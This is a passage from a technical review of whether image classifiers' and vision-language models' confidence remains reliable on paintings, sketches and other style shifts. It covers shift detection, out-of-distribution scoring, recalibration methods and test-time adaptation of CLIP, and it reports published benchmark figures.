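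Without labels, each method therefore relies on an assumption. The simple version of DoC works only if accuracy falls exactly as far as confidence, and the fitted line only if art behaves like degraded photographs. An overseer could test either assumption on a small labelled sample of the new images.

### Detecting a change without measuring the harm

An overseer has an easier problem if they only want to know whether something has changed. The test in *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2019) compares the whole distribution of confidences in a new batch with the distribution under normal conditions.

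The system first records its confidences on a reference set of ordinary images, which don't need labels. For every confidence level, it calculates the share of reference images at or below that level. It does the same for each new batch and finds the largest gap between the two shares, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The alarm goes off if the gap exceeds

$$\theta \approx \sqrt{\frac{-\ln(\alpha/2)}{2m}},$$

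where $m$ is the number of images in the batch and $\alpha$ the rate of false alarms that the overseer will accept. At a rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.16 for 100 images and 0.05 for 1,000.

Sun and Lampert did not test art, but their formula shows how the test would respond to it. The largest gap between the two distributions is never smaller than the difference in average confidence. In the invented example, average confidence fell by 32 points, so the gap is at least 0.32 and a batch of 100 sketches would almost certainly set off the alarm. For the ordinary ResNet-50 in the *PixMix* comparison, average confidence fell by at least 14.6 points on ImageNet-R, which is enough to set off the alarm with a batch of 1,000.

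Comparing whole distributions also catches changes that an alarm for low average confidence misses. Sun and Lampert gave five ImageNet networks batches of 1,000 photographs, each batch showing one kind of animal outside ImageNet's classes. KS(conf) detected all ten kinds. The low-average alarm missed every batch of blue whales, bobcats, seals and sheep. The networks were more confident on the bobcats than on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

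But a detected change may be harmless. With a large enough batch, KS(conf) detects even a trivial difference in confidence. Sun and Lampert also describe a supermarket where customers suddenly buy only cheap products. This changes the mix of images, which could set off the alarm even if the classifier recognises each product as well as before.

The size of the gap is also a poor measure of harm. Sun and Lampert replaced random pixels in photographs with black or white ones and tested a large network, NASNet-A. When they replaced 60% of the pixels, KS(conf) needed a batch of only 30 images to detect the problem reliably. At 80%, it needed 1,000, because the network's confidence had partly returned to normal even though the pictures were worse. At 100%, the images were pure noise, yet the network labelled them all "window screen" with higher average confidence than on ordinary photographs.

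Some harmful changes would be undetectable from confidence alone. In the invented mild shift for ConvNeXt, accuracy fell by 9 points but average confidence stayed the same. If the full distribution of confidences also stayed the same, KS(conf) could not detect the fall in accuracy, no matter how many images the overseer collected.

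## Can confidence tell a new style from a new kind of object?

In classifiers trained on photographs, confidence doesn't reliably distinguish a new style from a new kind of object. These classifiers tend to be slightly less confident on art showing objects they have a class for than on photographs of objects they have no class for. CLIP separates the two somewhat better, but it also does worse when the test includes art. Whether an overseer should want art flagged depends mainly on how accurate the classifier is on art.

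### A painted dog and an unknown object

A detector of new objects flags every image whose score falls below a threshold. If the score is the classifier's confidence, the detector may flag a painted dog that the classifier labelled correctly with 40% confidence. It may also miss a photograph of an object that belongs to none of the classifier's categories but was labelled with 95% confidence.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, say both errors arise because confidence measures how strongly a model prefers one known class over the others, rather than how familiar the image is. A network trained on cats and dogs learns only what separates cats from dogs, so it gives a confident answer for an aeroplane that happens to share some of those features. An ImageNet classifier often has low confidence on an ordinary photograph that shows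 objects from several of its classes, because more than one answer is right. Scores based on the logits separated such photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

*ImageNet-OOD* provides the clearest measurements on art. Its dataset contains 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. The photographs come from the same larger collection as ImageNet's, so they differ in subject but hardly in style. The dataset excludes ambiguous classes such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream, one of ImageNet's classes.

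They then tested 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The middle column below shows how well confidence separates images of known classes from photographs of new classes, measured by AUROC. The last column gives the AUROC when the confidence-based detector should also flag images of known classes that the network labelled wrongly.

| Images of known classes | Known classes against new ones | Right answers against all others |
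|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 48.0% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.4% | 76.8% |

With art as the known side, confidence was slightly worse than chance at detecting new objects, but still fairly good at separating right answers from everything else.

Part of the drop in the middle column comes from the extra mistakes on art. On photographs, confidence separated correctly labelled images from new classes with an AUROC of 86.9%, but wrongly labelled images from new classes with an AUROC of only 54.7%. Extra mistakes alone could not push AUROC below 54.7%, even if every artwork were mislabelled, so confidence must also have been lower on art than on photographs for correctly labelled images, wrongly labelled ones or both.

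The share of images flagged was lower among those the model labelled correctly. The researchers set each score's threshold to flag 75% of the new-class photographs, then counted how many correctly labelled images it also flagged.

| Score | Correct photographs flagged | Correct ImageNet-R images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 18.0% | 41.9% |
| Largest logit | 17.8% | 58.7% |
| ViM, which combines logits and features | 22.2% | 68.8% |
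| Distance to nearest neighbours | 57.8% | 83.1% |

With softmax confidence, a person would have to review 419 of every 1,000 correctly labelled renditions, and 250 of every 1,000 new objects would still go unreviewed.

The largest logit did worse than confidence on art, although it was 0.7 points better when all the images were photographs. A likely reason is that an unfamiliar style lowers the logits of all classes together, which doesn't change the softmax output.

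### Counting familiar objects in new styles as familiar

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argued in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the usual tests rewarded detectors for responding to how an image looked instead of whether its class was new. In those tests, images of new classes often came from a different source and so looked different.

They demonstrated this with a small network trained on handwritten digits, using printed letters and items of clothing as the new classes. One score used only the means and standard deviations of the network's first-layer feature maps, the same kind of statistics that AdaIN changes to restyle a picture. These statistics reveal little about which symbol an image contains, yet the score detected the letters and the clothing with AUROCs of 99.8% and 99.9%.

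Yang and colleagues therefore proposed full-spectrum detection, which has four groups of test images:

- images like those used in training
- known classes with a changed appearance
- new classes that resemble the known images (near)
- new classes that look very different (far)

A good score is higher for the first two groups than for the other two. Adding postal digits and photographed house numbers to the known side lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence from 88.8% to 32.5% for letters and from 99.4% to 39.7% for clothing.

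They also proposed a score that tries to subtract style:

$$\mathrm{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n),$$

where $x$ stands for the network's final features and $x_n$ for the first-layer statistics. An image scores highly if its final features are common in the training data even though its style is not. SEM raised the two AUROCs to 96.7% and 80.2%. However, the formula assumes that style and content vary independently, which fails if, say, most of the cartoons a system receives show animals. Yang and colleagues tested it on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, but not on art.

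### What the full-spectrum score hides

*OpenOOD v1.5* applied this test to ImageNet. The standard version uses 45,000 ImageNet photographs as the known-class images. The full-spectrum version adds 10,000 newer photographs from ImageNet-V2, 10,000 degraded ones from ImageNet-C and all 30,000 images from ImageNet-R to that known-class set. Both versions use the same new-class images.

AUROC on the combined set is a weighted average. If ordinary photographs make up a share $w$ of the known images, then

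$$A_{\text{full}} = w\,A_{\text{photo}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{shifted}}.$$

Here $w$ is 45/95, so the published results for a ResNet-50 with softmax confidence imply how it did on the added images alone.

| | Photographs only | Full spectrum | Added images alone (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, near new classes | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47% |
| AUROC, far new classes | 85.2% | 72.3% | 61% |
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 54.4% | 35% |

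The full-spectrum AUROC of 60.8% averages a decent result on photographs with one slightly below chance, 47%, on the added images. ImageNet-R makes up only three fifths of those images, so the 47% doesn't measure performance on art alone, but it is close to the 48.0% from *ImageNet-OOD*. An overseer who receives mostly art should expect an AUROC near the one in the last column.

Most of the other detectors in *OpenOOD v1.5* also lost more than 10 points on near classes. The smallest loss, from 72.9% to 66.2%, was for a method that sorts classes into broad groups before choosing among them.

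Newer detectors also score lower in the full-spectrum test. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, compared ten detectors on the same kinds of images. With a vision transformer, the largest logit's average AUROC fell from 82.5% to 68.2% in the full-spectrum test. Their own method divides an image into six parts, classifies each part and checks whether that combination of classes occurred in the training images. Its average was the best in both tests but still fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. With features from DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, its average fell from 87.8% to 77.4%.

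### Does CLIP separate style from novelty?

All the art in the full-spectrum test in *OpenOOD v1.5* shows known classes. A detector that accepted anything resembling a drawing as a known class would therefore do well without recognising any objects.

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, closed this loophole by putting art on both sides. They grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes under 558 parent categories and split the classes within each parent, which gave 500 known and 500 new classes. Dalmatians are known, for example, and Great Pyrenees dogs are new. They applied the same split to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. The art comprises 14,755 images of known classes and 15,245 of new ones. (They list 987 classes for ImageNet-R, which must be a mistake because it has only 200.)

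The study tested nine detectors based on a mid-sized CLIP model, four of which were tuned on a few ImageNet photographs. The table shows AUROC for five of the nine. MCM is softmax confidence over the names of the known classes, and CoOp uses the same score after prompt tuning.

| Detector | Tuned on photographs | ImageNet only | All four sets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | no | 74.3% | 68.8% | 5.5 points |
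| NegLabel | no | 72.2% | 68.5% | 3.7 points |
| CLIPN-A | no | 77.1% | 69.8% | 7.3 points |
| CoOp | 16 per class | 76.6% | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| NegPrompt | 16 per class | 81.0% | 75.1% | 5.8 points |

Noda and colleagues plotted the AUROC for each set separately. All nine detectors did best on ImageNet, then ImageNet-V2, then ImageNet-R, and worst on ImageNet-C, where AUROC was more than 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Art therefore hurt detection more than a new collection of photographs did, but less than blur and noise did.

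They conclude that tuning on a few photographs makes detectors more sensitive to changes in appearance. Their averages support this only weakly. The four tuned detectors lost 5.9 points on average and the five untuned ones lost 5.3, and CLIPN-A, an untuned detector, lost the most. The results by dataset are better evidence, because the gap between ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R was noticeably wider for CoOp and NegPrompt than for the untuned detectors. The fairest comparison is between MCM and CoOp, which use the same score. Tuning increased the loss from 5.5 to 7.2 points, but CoOp still performed slightly better on the combined test.

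Another test suggests that CLIP's confidence handles art better than that of ImageNet networks. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) took its known classes from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and two sets of photographs, and its new classes from ordinary ImageNet photographs. CLIP's confidence, scored with MCM, had an AUROC of 66.3%. The known images are not all art, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 48.0% for ImageNet networks, but CLIP's training on web art would explain a higher score. A new method that examines an object's parts and how they fit together reached 79.6%, but it processed roughly one image per second, compared with 89 for MCM. Its fast version reached only 68.3%.

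### Should an overseer want art flagged?

*OpenOOD v1.5* argues that a detector should accept familiar objects in any style. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a painted dog unknown. If the system withholds its answer whenever the detector flags an image, flagging art also wastes any ability the classifier has to recognise the objects in it.

Li and colleagues add that engineers design networks so that harmless changes in appearance don't affect the output, so using the output to detect those changes works against the design. They also trained a small network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. It became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on known classes under covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

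The argument for flagging art is that the classifier may mislabel most of it. ResNet-50 labelled only 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly, even when choosing among just 200 classes. A perfect full-spectrum detector would flag none of the images ResNet-50 mislabelled, because they all show known objects.

This conflict also appears in real scores. In *ImageNet-OOD*, the largest logit was better than confidence at separating new classes from photographs of known classes that the model mislabelled (61.8% against 54.7%). But it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones within the known classes (77.7% against 86.4%). It ranked the mislabelled photographs higher, which makes new objects easier to find but mistakes harder to find.

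For an overseer who cares about mistakes, a simple cost comparison settles whether to flag a whole style. Suppose a review costs $c$, a wrong answer costs $L$, the reviewer is always right and the classifier's accuracy on the style is $a$. Reviewing everything is cheaper when

$$c < (1-a)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad a < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a mistake costs as much as five reviews, accepting all of a model's answers is cheaper than reviewing them all only when the model is more than 80% accurate. For 1,000 renditions, ResNet-50 would make 639 mistakes, which cost as much as about 3,200 reviews. The large CLIP model with 87.7% accuracy on ImageNet-R would make 123, which cost as much as 615 reviews. The overseer should therefore have a person review the art when using ResNet-50 but accept the CLIP model's answers, even though the pictures and the costs of reviews and mistakes are the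 same. If confidence ranks errors well on that style, reviewing only the least confident answers may be cheaper than reviewing or accepting them all.

The rule doesn't apply to an overseer who wants to find new kinds of object, perhaps to add classes to the system. The full-spectrum definition is the right one for that purpose.

Using the rule requires labelled examples to measure accuracy on the style and a way to detect when the style appears. Tests on whole batches can help detect it, but scores for single images often miss mild shifts. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* reports that most detectors separated ImageNet-V2 from ImageNet with an AUROC of only 54% to 59%, and did better on larger shifts. A network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet typically loses about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, so even an overseer who wanted every shift flagged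 would miss some harmful ones.

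## Can recalibration or retraining make confidence reliable on art?

Recalibration and retraining can make confidence on art more reliable, but substantial error usually remains. A temperature fitted on photographs helps little. Adding unrelated images to the calibration data, averaging several networks, or retraining with unlabelled images of the new style helps more. Of these, only retraining requires examples of the new style. Methods that adapt CLIP by making its answers more certain tend to make its confidence less reliable.

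### What one temperature can do

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between logits and lowers confidence. The largest logit stays the largest, so the answers and the accuracy don't change. To choose $T$, an engineer takes labelled photographs that the network has not trained on and minimises the average of $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Setting the derivative to zero gives

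$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k p_{i,k}\, z_{i,k}.$$

The left side is the average logit of the correct class. The right side is the average logit weighted by the network's probabilities, and it falls as the temperature $T$ rises. The network makes more mistakes on sketches, so the correct class tends to have a lower logit relative to the others, and the two sides are equal at a higher temperature.

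Suppose a two-class classifier always gives the class it picks a logit 4 higher than the other class. It classifies 88% of photographs and 62% of sketches correctly.

| Temperature | Confidence on every image | Error on photographs | Error on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, fitted on photographs | 88% | none | 26 points too high |
| 3.6, fitted on an even mix | 75% | 13 points too low | 13 points too high |
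| 8.2, fitted on sketches | 62% | 26 points too low | none |

No single temperature gives the right confidence for both kinds of image, because their logits are identical and the method uses nothing else. To give the sketches lower confidence, the method would need more information, such as the overall level of the logits, the features or another network's answers. The middle row also shows how a pooled test can mislead, since the classifier has an ECE of zero on the even mix even though its confidence isn't right for both kinds of image.

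Rescaling confidence with a single temperature also does little to improve referral, because a modest change of temperature usually leaves the ranking of images by confidence almost unchanged. If an overseer sets the threshold so that the system answers the 80% of photographs with the highest confidence, the threshold moves with the confidences, and the system refers almost the same images as before. Rescaling matters more when the threshold is a fixed probability, such as 90%, or when the overseer averages confidence to estimate accuracy.

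### Recalibrated networks on art

Kim and Kwon fitted a single temperature on ImageNet photographs and tested it on art. They also tested their own method, which chooses a separate temperature for each image. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Network | ImageNet-R, before | One temperature | Temperature per image | ImageNet-Sketch, before | One temperature | Temperature per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
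| DenseNet201 | 26.8 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 28.1 | 25.6 | 17.1 |
| ResNet18 | 23.0 | 19.8 | 11.8 | 21.9 | 18.8 | 11.5 |
| VGG16 | 22.9 | 17.6 | 9.2 | 22.3 | 17.3 | 10.2 |
| WideResNet40 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 10.9 | 30.6 | 24.7 | 13.6 |

Adjusting confidence with a single temperature removed only 2 to 6 points of calibration error. More flexible corrections, such as splines and a form of isotonic regression, left the average ECE on ImageNet-R at about 24%, compared with 21% for the single temperature. They fit the relationship between confidence and accuracy on photographs more closely, but that relationship changes on art.

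In tests by Dong and colleagues, temperature scaling lowered ECE on ImageNet-Sketch by 0.8 to 2.1 points, from starting values above 55%. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that when a network starts out underconfident, recalibrating it on photographs can even make its calibration worse under a severe shift.

### A temperature for each image

Kim and Kwon's method did better because it uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. They measure this level by the energy,

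$$F(z) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Subtracting 10 from every logit raises the energy by 10. The method works in three steps:

1. Compute the energies of 12,500 labelled ImageNet photographs and 3,500 unrelated images, such as close-ups of textures.
2. Fit one normal curve, $P_{\text{right}}$, to the energies of correctly classified photographs. Fit another, $P_{\text{wrong}}$, to those of misclassified photographs and unrelated images.
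3. Give each new image the temperature
$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{right}}(F) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(F),$$
where $T_0$ is the ordinary temperature, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ minimise the squared difference between the probabilities and the labels.

The method can therefore lower confidence on an image whose energy is typical of mistakes. It needs no art images and doesn't change the model's answers.

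Its formula has a weakness on very unfamiliar images, though, because both curves approach zero far from the data used to fit them. If a style produced energies well beyond those of the unrelated images, the temperature would return to $T_0$ and the correction would vanish.

The results on art also cover only four convolutional networks. On degraded photographs, the method improved a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, by just 0.3 points. A method can also lower calibration error without making confidence much better at ranking inputs. When Kim and Kwon used a DenseNet201's confidence to separate ImageNet photographs from textures, their method raised AUROC from 81.4% to 82.3%.

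Much of the benefit may come from the unrelated images rather than the energy. When Kim and Kwon left those images out, their method did no better than ordinary temperature scaling for either of the two ImageNet networks they tested on degraded photographs.

### Adding unrelated images to the calibration data

Roschewitz and colleagues tested this explanation by giving other recalibration methods the same unrelated images. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Four are medical, one uses photographs from wildlife cameras, two use groups of ImageNet classes, and the last is DomainNet. For DomainNet, they trained on 217,630 "real" images and tested on the other five domains. Many of the networks started from random weights, so art was a new style for them.

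Roschewitz and colleagues included unrelated images in temperature scaling by labelling each one as equally likely to belong to every class. The loss on such an image is smallest when all classes get the same probability, so these images raise the temperature. The researchers used images of textures, about one for every ten calibration images, which would be roughly 2,400 for DomainNet.

For single networks, the methods that used unrelated images had the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks. Ordinary temperature scaling with these images was at least as good as Kim and Kwon's method. When every method used the images, the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

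In the two-class example, if textures also get a lead of 4, adding one sketch for every ten photographs lowers confidence on every image from 88% to 85%. With several hundred classes, it falls to about 80% if all the losing classes tie. The lower confidence reduces the classifier's overconfidence on sketches but makes it underconfident on photographs.

But the single temperature still applies equally to sketches and photographs, so it may reduce confidence too much for a mild change of style and far too little for a severe one. Roschewitz and colleagues saw a trade-off between calibration on familiar and shifted images on five of the eight tasks. They don't list DomainNet among the five, so the trade-off there may be small.

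The DomainNet results appear only as plots averaged over its shifted domains. These plots support the ranking of the methods but don't show the exact error for paintings or sketches, and a large gain on one style could hide a small loss on another.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's features lie from known examples. That distance should supply some of the missing information about style. The method helped a lot on mammograms, had little effect on several tasks, and worsened calibration on tissue images when they combined it with certain other methods.

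### Training a network to be less certain

An engineer can also discourage high confidence during training. Label smoothing replaces the usual target, which is 100% for the correct class, with

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\lambda)\,y_k + \frac{\lambda}{K}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$ and DomainNet's 345 classes, the target for the correct class is about 95%. Entropy regularisation subtracts from the loss a multiple of the entropy of the network's probabilities, which rewards the network for spreading probability over more classes.

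Roschewitz and colleagues found that, without recalibration, networks trained with both methods together had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On the two tasks made from ImageNet classes, their ECE was half that of ordinary networks. Neither method was as consistent alone. The researchers applied each method at the same strength on every task and chose those strengths using familiar images, so the result does not depend on knowing the shift in advance.

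After recalibration, the training loss made no consistent difference. Training for lower confidence is therefore mainly useful when nobody will recalibrate the network afterwards. (Training on repainted photographs is a separate option, which also lowered calibration error on art in the *PixMix* comparison.)

Starting from a pretrained network helped more reliably. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, SigLIP and two networks pretrained without labels, DINOv2 and MAE. These models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the recalibration method. A transformer that started from DINOv2's weights was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so size does not explain the difference.

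On DomainNet, however, part of this advantage probably comes from the art that models such as CLIP saw in pretraining.

### Averaging several networks

An ensemble runs several networks on the same image and averages their probabilities. This can add information that a single temperature doesn't provide. If three networks each give 90% to the same class, the average is 90%, but if each gives 90% to a different class, no class can average more than 37%. A sketch that the networks classify differently therefore gets low confidence, even if each network is confident.

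Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than single networks. When they recalibrated the ensembles, fitting a temperature to each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted images, while fitting one temperature to the averaged probabilities tended to be better on familiar images.

The likely reason is that networks sometimes disagree on photographs too, which lowers the average confidence, while averaging often makes the answers more accurate. An ensemble of calibrated networks is therefore somewhat underconfident on photographs. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes this underconfidence, and with it the protection against overconfidence on art.

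Using unrelated images helped single networks but often made ensembles less well calibrated on both familiar and shifted images. Averaging had already lowered the ensembles' confidence, and the unrelated images may have lowered it too far. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained networks, each with its own ordinary temperature, gave the best results overall.

Training the members with label smoothing and entropy regularisation improved the calibration of ensembles without recalibration under shift on all eight tasks. However, it raised ECE on familiar images for five of them, including DomainNet.

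Averaging does not lower confidence when all the members make the same mistake, as networks trained on the same photographs may do.

### Retraining with unlabelled art

If the overseer already has images in the new style, an engineer can use them without labelling them. Dong and colleagues turned their condition for calibration under shift into a training loss. The expectation consistency loss (ECL) penalises differences in how easy artworks and photographs with the same confidence are for the network:

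$$L_{\text{ECL}} = \sum_j w_j\,\bigl|\,\hat{E}_{\text{photo},j} - \hat{E}_{\text{art},j}\,\bigr|.$$

Here $j$ is a confidence level, $w_j$ the share of artworks at that level, and $\hat{E}$ the average estimated chance that the answer is right. The artworks have no labels, so an extra output layer, trained on labelled photographs, estimates this chance for each image. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a multiple of ECL. If the average estimated chance is lower for artworks at 90% confidence than for photographs at 90%, training changes the network until the two averages match.

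| Network tested on ImageNet-Sketch | Ordinary training | One temperature | PseudoCal | ECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 17.3 | 14.6 |
| DenseNet161 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| ViT-L | 55.8 | 53.7 | 15.7 | 12.9 |

(All figures are ECE in percent. PseudoCal also uses unlabelled sketches, which it blends to imitate labelled ones.)

ECL removed more than three quarters of the calibration error for each network, while accuracy rose by about one point. On PACS, ECE fell from 23–33% to 6–8% on paintings. It fell to 2–8% on cartoons and to 3–10% on sketches. The PACS networks had also trained on art, so these results are less informative about a network that has seen only photographs.

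The improvements on ImageNet-Sketch are large partly because the starting points were unusually poor. ECL still left 12% to 15% error, close to the 10% to 17% that Kim and Kwon's method left on the same sketches without using any art. This comparison weakens the case for retraining whenever a new style appears, although it does not show that the methods are equally good, because the networks differ.

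Another method, TransCal, uses unlabelled sketches to correct for the shift, giving more weight to photographs that resemble them. It still left ECE at 60% for ResNet152, perhaps because few photographs resemble a sketch closely enough.

ECL relies on a layer that estimates the chance of a right answer. That layer learned from photographs, so it may be wrong about sketches for the same reasons as the classifier. If it gives the classifier's answers on a drawn cat and a photographed dog the same chance of being right, the loss can be small even though the classifier gets the cat wrong. The measured results suggest that the estimates were good enough on these sketches, but an overseer would need labels to confirm this for another style.

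### Adaptation that makes CLIP more certain

Some methods adapt CLIP to each image as it classifies them. A common one, test-time prompt tuning, creates many altered copies of the image and keeps those for which CLIP's probabilities have the lowest entropy, meaning they are most concentrated on a few classes. It averages the probabilities for these copies, then changes the prompt (the text around the class names) to lower the entropy of the average.

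Entropy is calculated without labels, so making the model more certain of a wrong answer lowers entropy just as well as making it more certain of a right one. Because the method is designed to lower entropy, it tends to raise confidence, and the increase is poor evidence that the answer is right.

Hebbalaguppe, Kandar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on two CLIP models in *Prompting without Panic*. They also report results for two methods meant to limit the damage. C-TPT keeps the text vectors of different classes spread apart. TCA, their own method, does the same, but it also adds descriptive words to each class name and keeps the different descriptions of a class close together.

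| Model and method | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-R ECE | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 CLIP, not adapted | 56.0 | 2.1 | 33.3 | 3.2 |
| Prompt tuning | 58.9 | 9.2 | 35.1 | 13.7 |
| C-TPT | 58.0 | 4.6 | 35.1 | 9.7 |
| TCA | 54.8 | 1.3 | 32.8 | 6.2 |
| ViT-B/16 CLIP, not adapted | 74.0 | 3.6 | 46.1 | 5.0 |
| Prompt tuning | 76.7 | 4.4 | 47.5 | 16.1 |
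| C-TPT | 76.0 | 1.5 | 47.9 | 7.4 |
| TCA | 72.8 | 5.1 | 45.1 | 8.6 |

(All figures are percentages.)

Prompt tuning raised the ViT-B/16 model's accuracy on sketches by 1.4 points but more than tripled its ECE. If the tuned model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose by at least 12 points. The effect on ImageNet-R was much smaller, possibly because the model was underconfident there before tuning and some of the added confidence corrected that.

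TCA limited the damage on sketches but did not remove it. For both models, ECE stayed higher than without adaptation, and accuracy was slightly lower. TCA did better when it combined four prompt wordings, but its ECE of 4.8% for ViT-B/16 only matched that of the original model with one wording and no adaptation. In this test, an overseer who wants reliable confidence on sketches would do better to use CLIP without adaptation.

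The gains in accuracy also depend on how the methods are tested. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods in shared code. C-TPT lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 74.0% to 71.7% on ImageNet-R and from 46.1% to 44.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, whereas Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found gains on both. On ImageNet-Sketch, the best method reached 52.1%, but another fell to 35.8%.

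Huang and colleagues defend entropy as a guide for adaptation. Across batches of images, accuracy correlated with average confidence at 0.92 and with entropy at −0.93. This supports using confidence to tell which batches are harder. It doesn't show that confidence matches accuracy, because a model that is 15 points overconfident on every batch would still have a perfect correlation. The correlation may also weaken once a method minimises entropy.

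Test-time prompt tuning normally resets the prompt after each image. When Huang and colleagues let the changes accumulate instead, accuracy fell below 10% within four blocks of 500 images and ended at about 3%. Each update was meant to lower entropy regardless of accuracy, so confidence may well have stayed high as accuracy fell. A monitor can avoid this problem by reading confidence from a second copy of CLIP that never adapts.

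### Choosing a remedy before the style is known

ECL and PseudoCal need images of the new style, so they can't help when that style first appears. Of the remedies available in advance, an ensemble of pretrained networks, each calibrated on photographs before averaging, has the best support. It is also one of the few that can lower confidence on a particular image because it is difficult. The ensemble takes about three times as much compute to run as one network, and nobody has reported how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones on art alone.

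If the system can run only one network, adding unrelated images to its calibration data is a low-effort alternative. This should make average confidence a better estimate of accuracy, but it will do little to identify which sketches to refer. It also makes the network somewhat underconfident on photographs, which means more needless referrals if the threshold is a fixed probability.

Before deployment, the overseer could calibrate each candidate system on photographs and compare the systems' errors on paintings, cartoons and sketches held out from training and calibration. The worst result is more useful than the average, because the next style may resemble the hardest one. When a new style appears, the overseer can label 100 examples and estimate accuracy with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Those examples are enough to detect a 20-point gap between average confidence and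 accuracy, and to fit a separate temperature for the new style if the system can recognise that style.

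## Is confidence that a model states in words more reliable?

Confidence stated in words is probably not more reliable. The number a vision-language model writes down is usually a worse guide to its errors than the probabilities it computed while writing the answer. Training makes this number more reliable on some tasks but not others. Most of the evidence comes from damaged photographs and maths problems, and very little involves art.

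### Three ways to get a confidence

A generative vision-language model reads an image and a question, then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike CLIP, it doesn't score a fixed list of class names, so an overseer has to measure its confidence another way.

One way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave models an image and a list of classes and asked for an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a reason. The model generates this confidence as text, like the rest of its response. It isn't calculated from the probability of the answer, so a model can write "0.9" after an answer it had a low probability of giving.

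Another way to measure confidence is to read the token probabilities. At each step the model applies a softmax to its whole vocabulary, so every token it writes has a probability. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probabilities of the letters are similar to a classifier's softmax output. For longer answers, averaging the token probabilities can overstate the model's confidence. Suppose the name of an object takes three tokens with probabilities of 40%, 100% and 100%, because the first token determines the other two. The average is 80%, but the probability of the whole name is only 40%.

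Unlike a classifier, a model that takes a prompt can also change its answers when the prompt is reworded. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, Gavrikov and colleagues moved a model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the prompt.

The third way is to ask repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. *Uncertainty-o* (2025) varies the prompt, groups the replies by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten replies are "violin" and three are "guitar", the entropy is 0.61, and if all ten match, it is zero. This needs no access to the model's probabilities, but it requires running the model ten times. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) combines the variety of the replies with the model's internal probabilities. Neither score will detect a mistake that the model makes every time with high probability. *Generative Score Inference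 for Multimodal Data* (2026) reports invented answers even when a model appears highly confident.

### What has been measured on art

Nobody seems to have published a calibration error or an AUROC for stated confidence on paintings, sketches or cartoons. Han and colleagues asked GPT-4V and LLaVA for their confidence on images from PACS and DomainNet, but they tabulated only accuracy and reported stated confidence only in individual examples. In one example, GPT-4V described a stylized guitar correctly, expressed high confidence in that identification, and then chose "person" as its answer.

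PACS would be a weak test of stated confidence for a model like GPT-4V, which labelled 96.9% of a PACS sample correctly. It could have written "0.97" every time and been well calibrated overall. It labelled 68.0% of a DomainNet sample correctly, which leaves far more errors for testing whether it states lower confidence when it is wrong. Both samples include photographs, so neither figure measures accuracy on artistic styles alone.

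The best evidence on token probabilities is still the test with conflicting shapes and textures, in which three older models showed almost no uncertainty, but its images are filtered photographs. Newer measurements use other material. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's token confidence had an AUROC of 91.3% on one general test of image understanding and 74.0% on another, so even without a change of style, a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the next. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) studies stated confidence on multidisciplinary questions, video, factual questions and maths. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers art, but its task is dating works, not recognising what they show.

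### Two small models on damaged photographs

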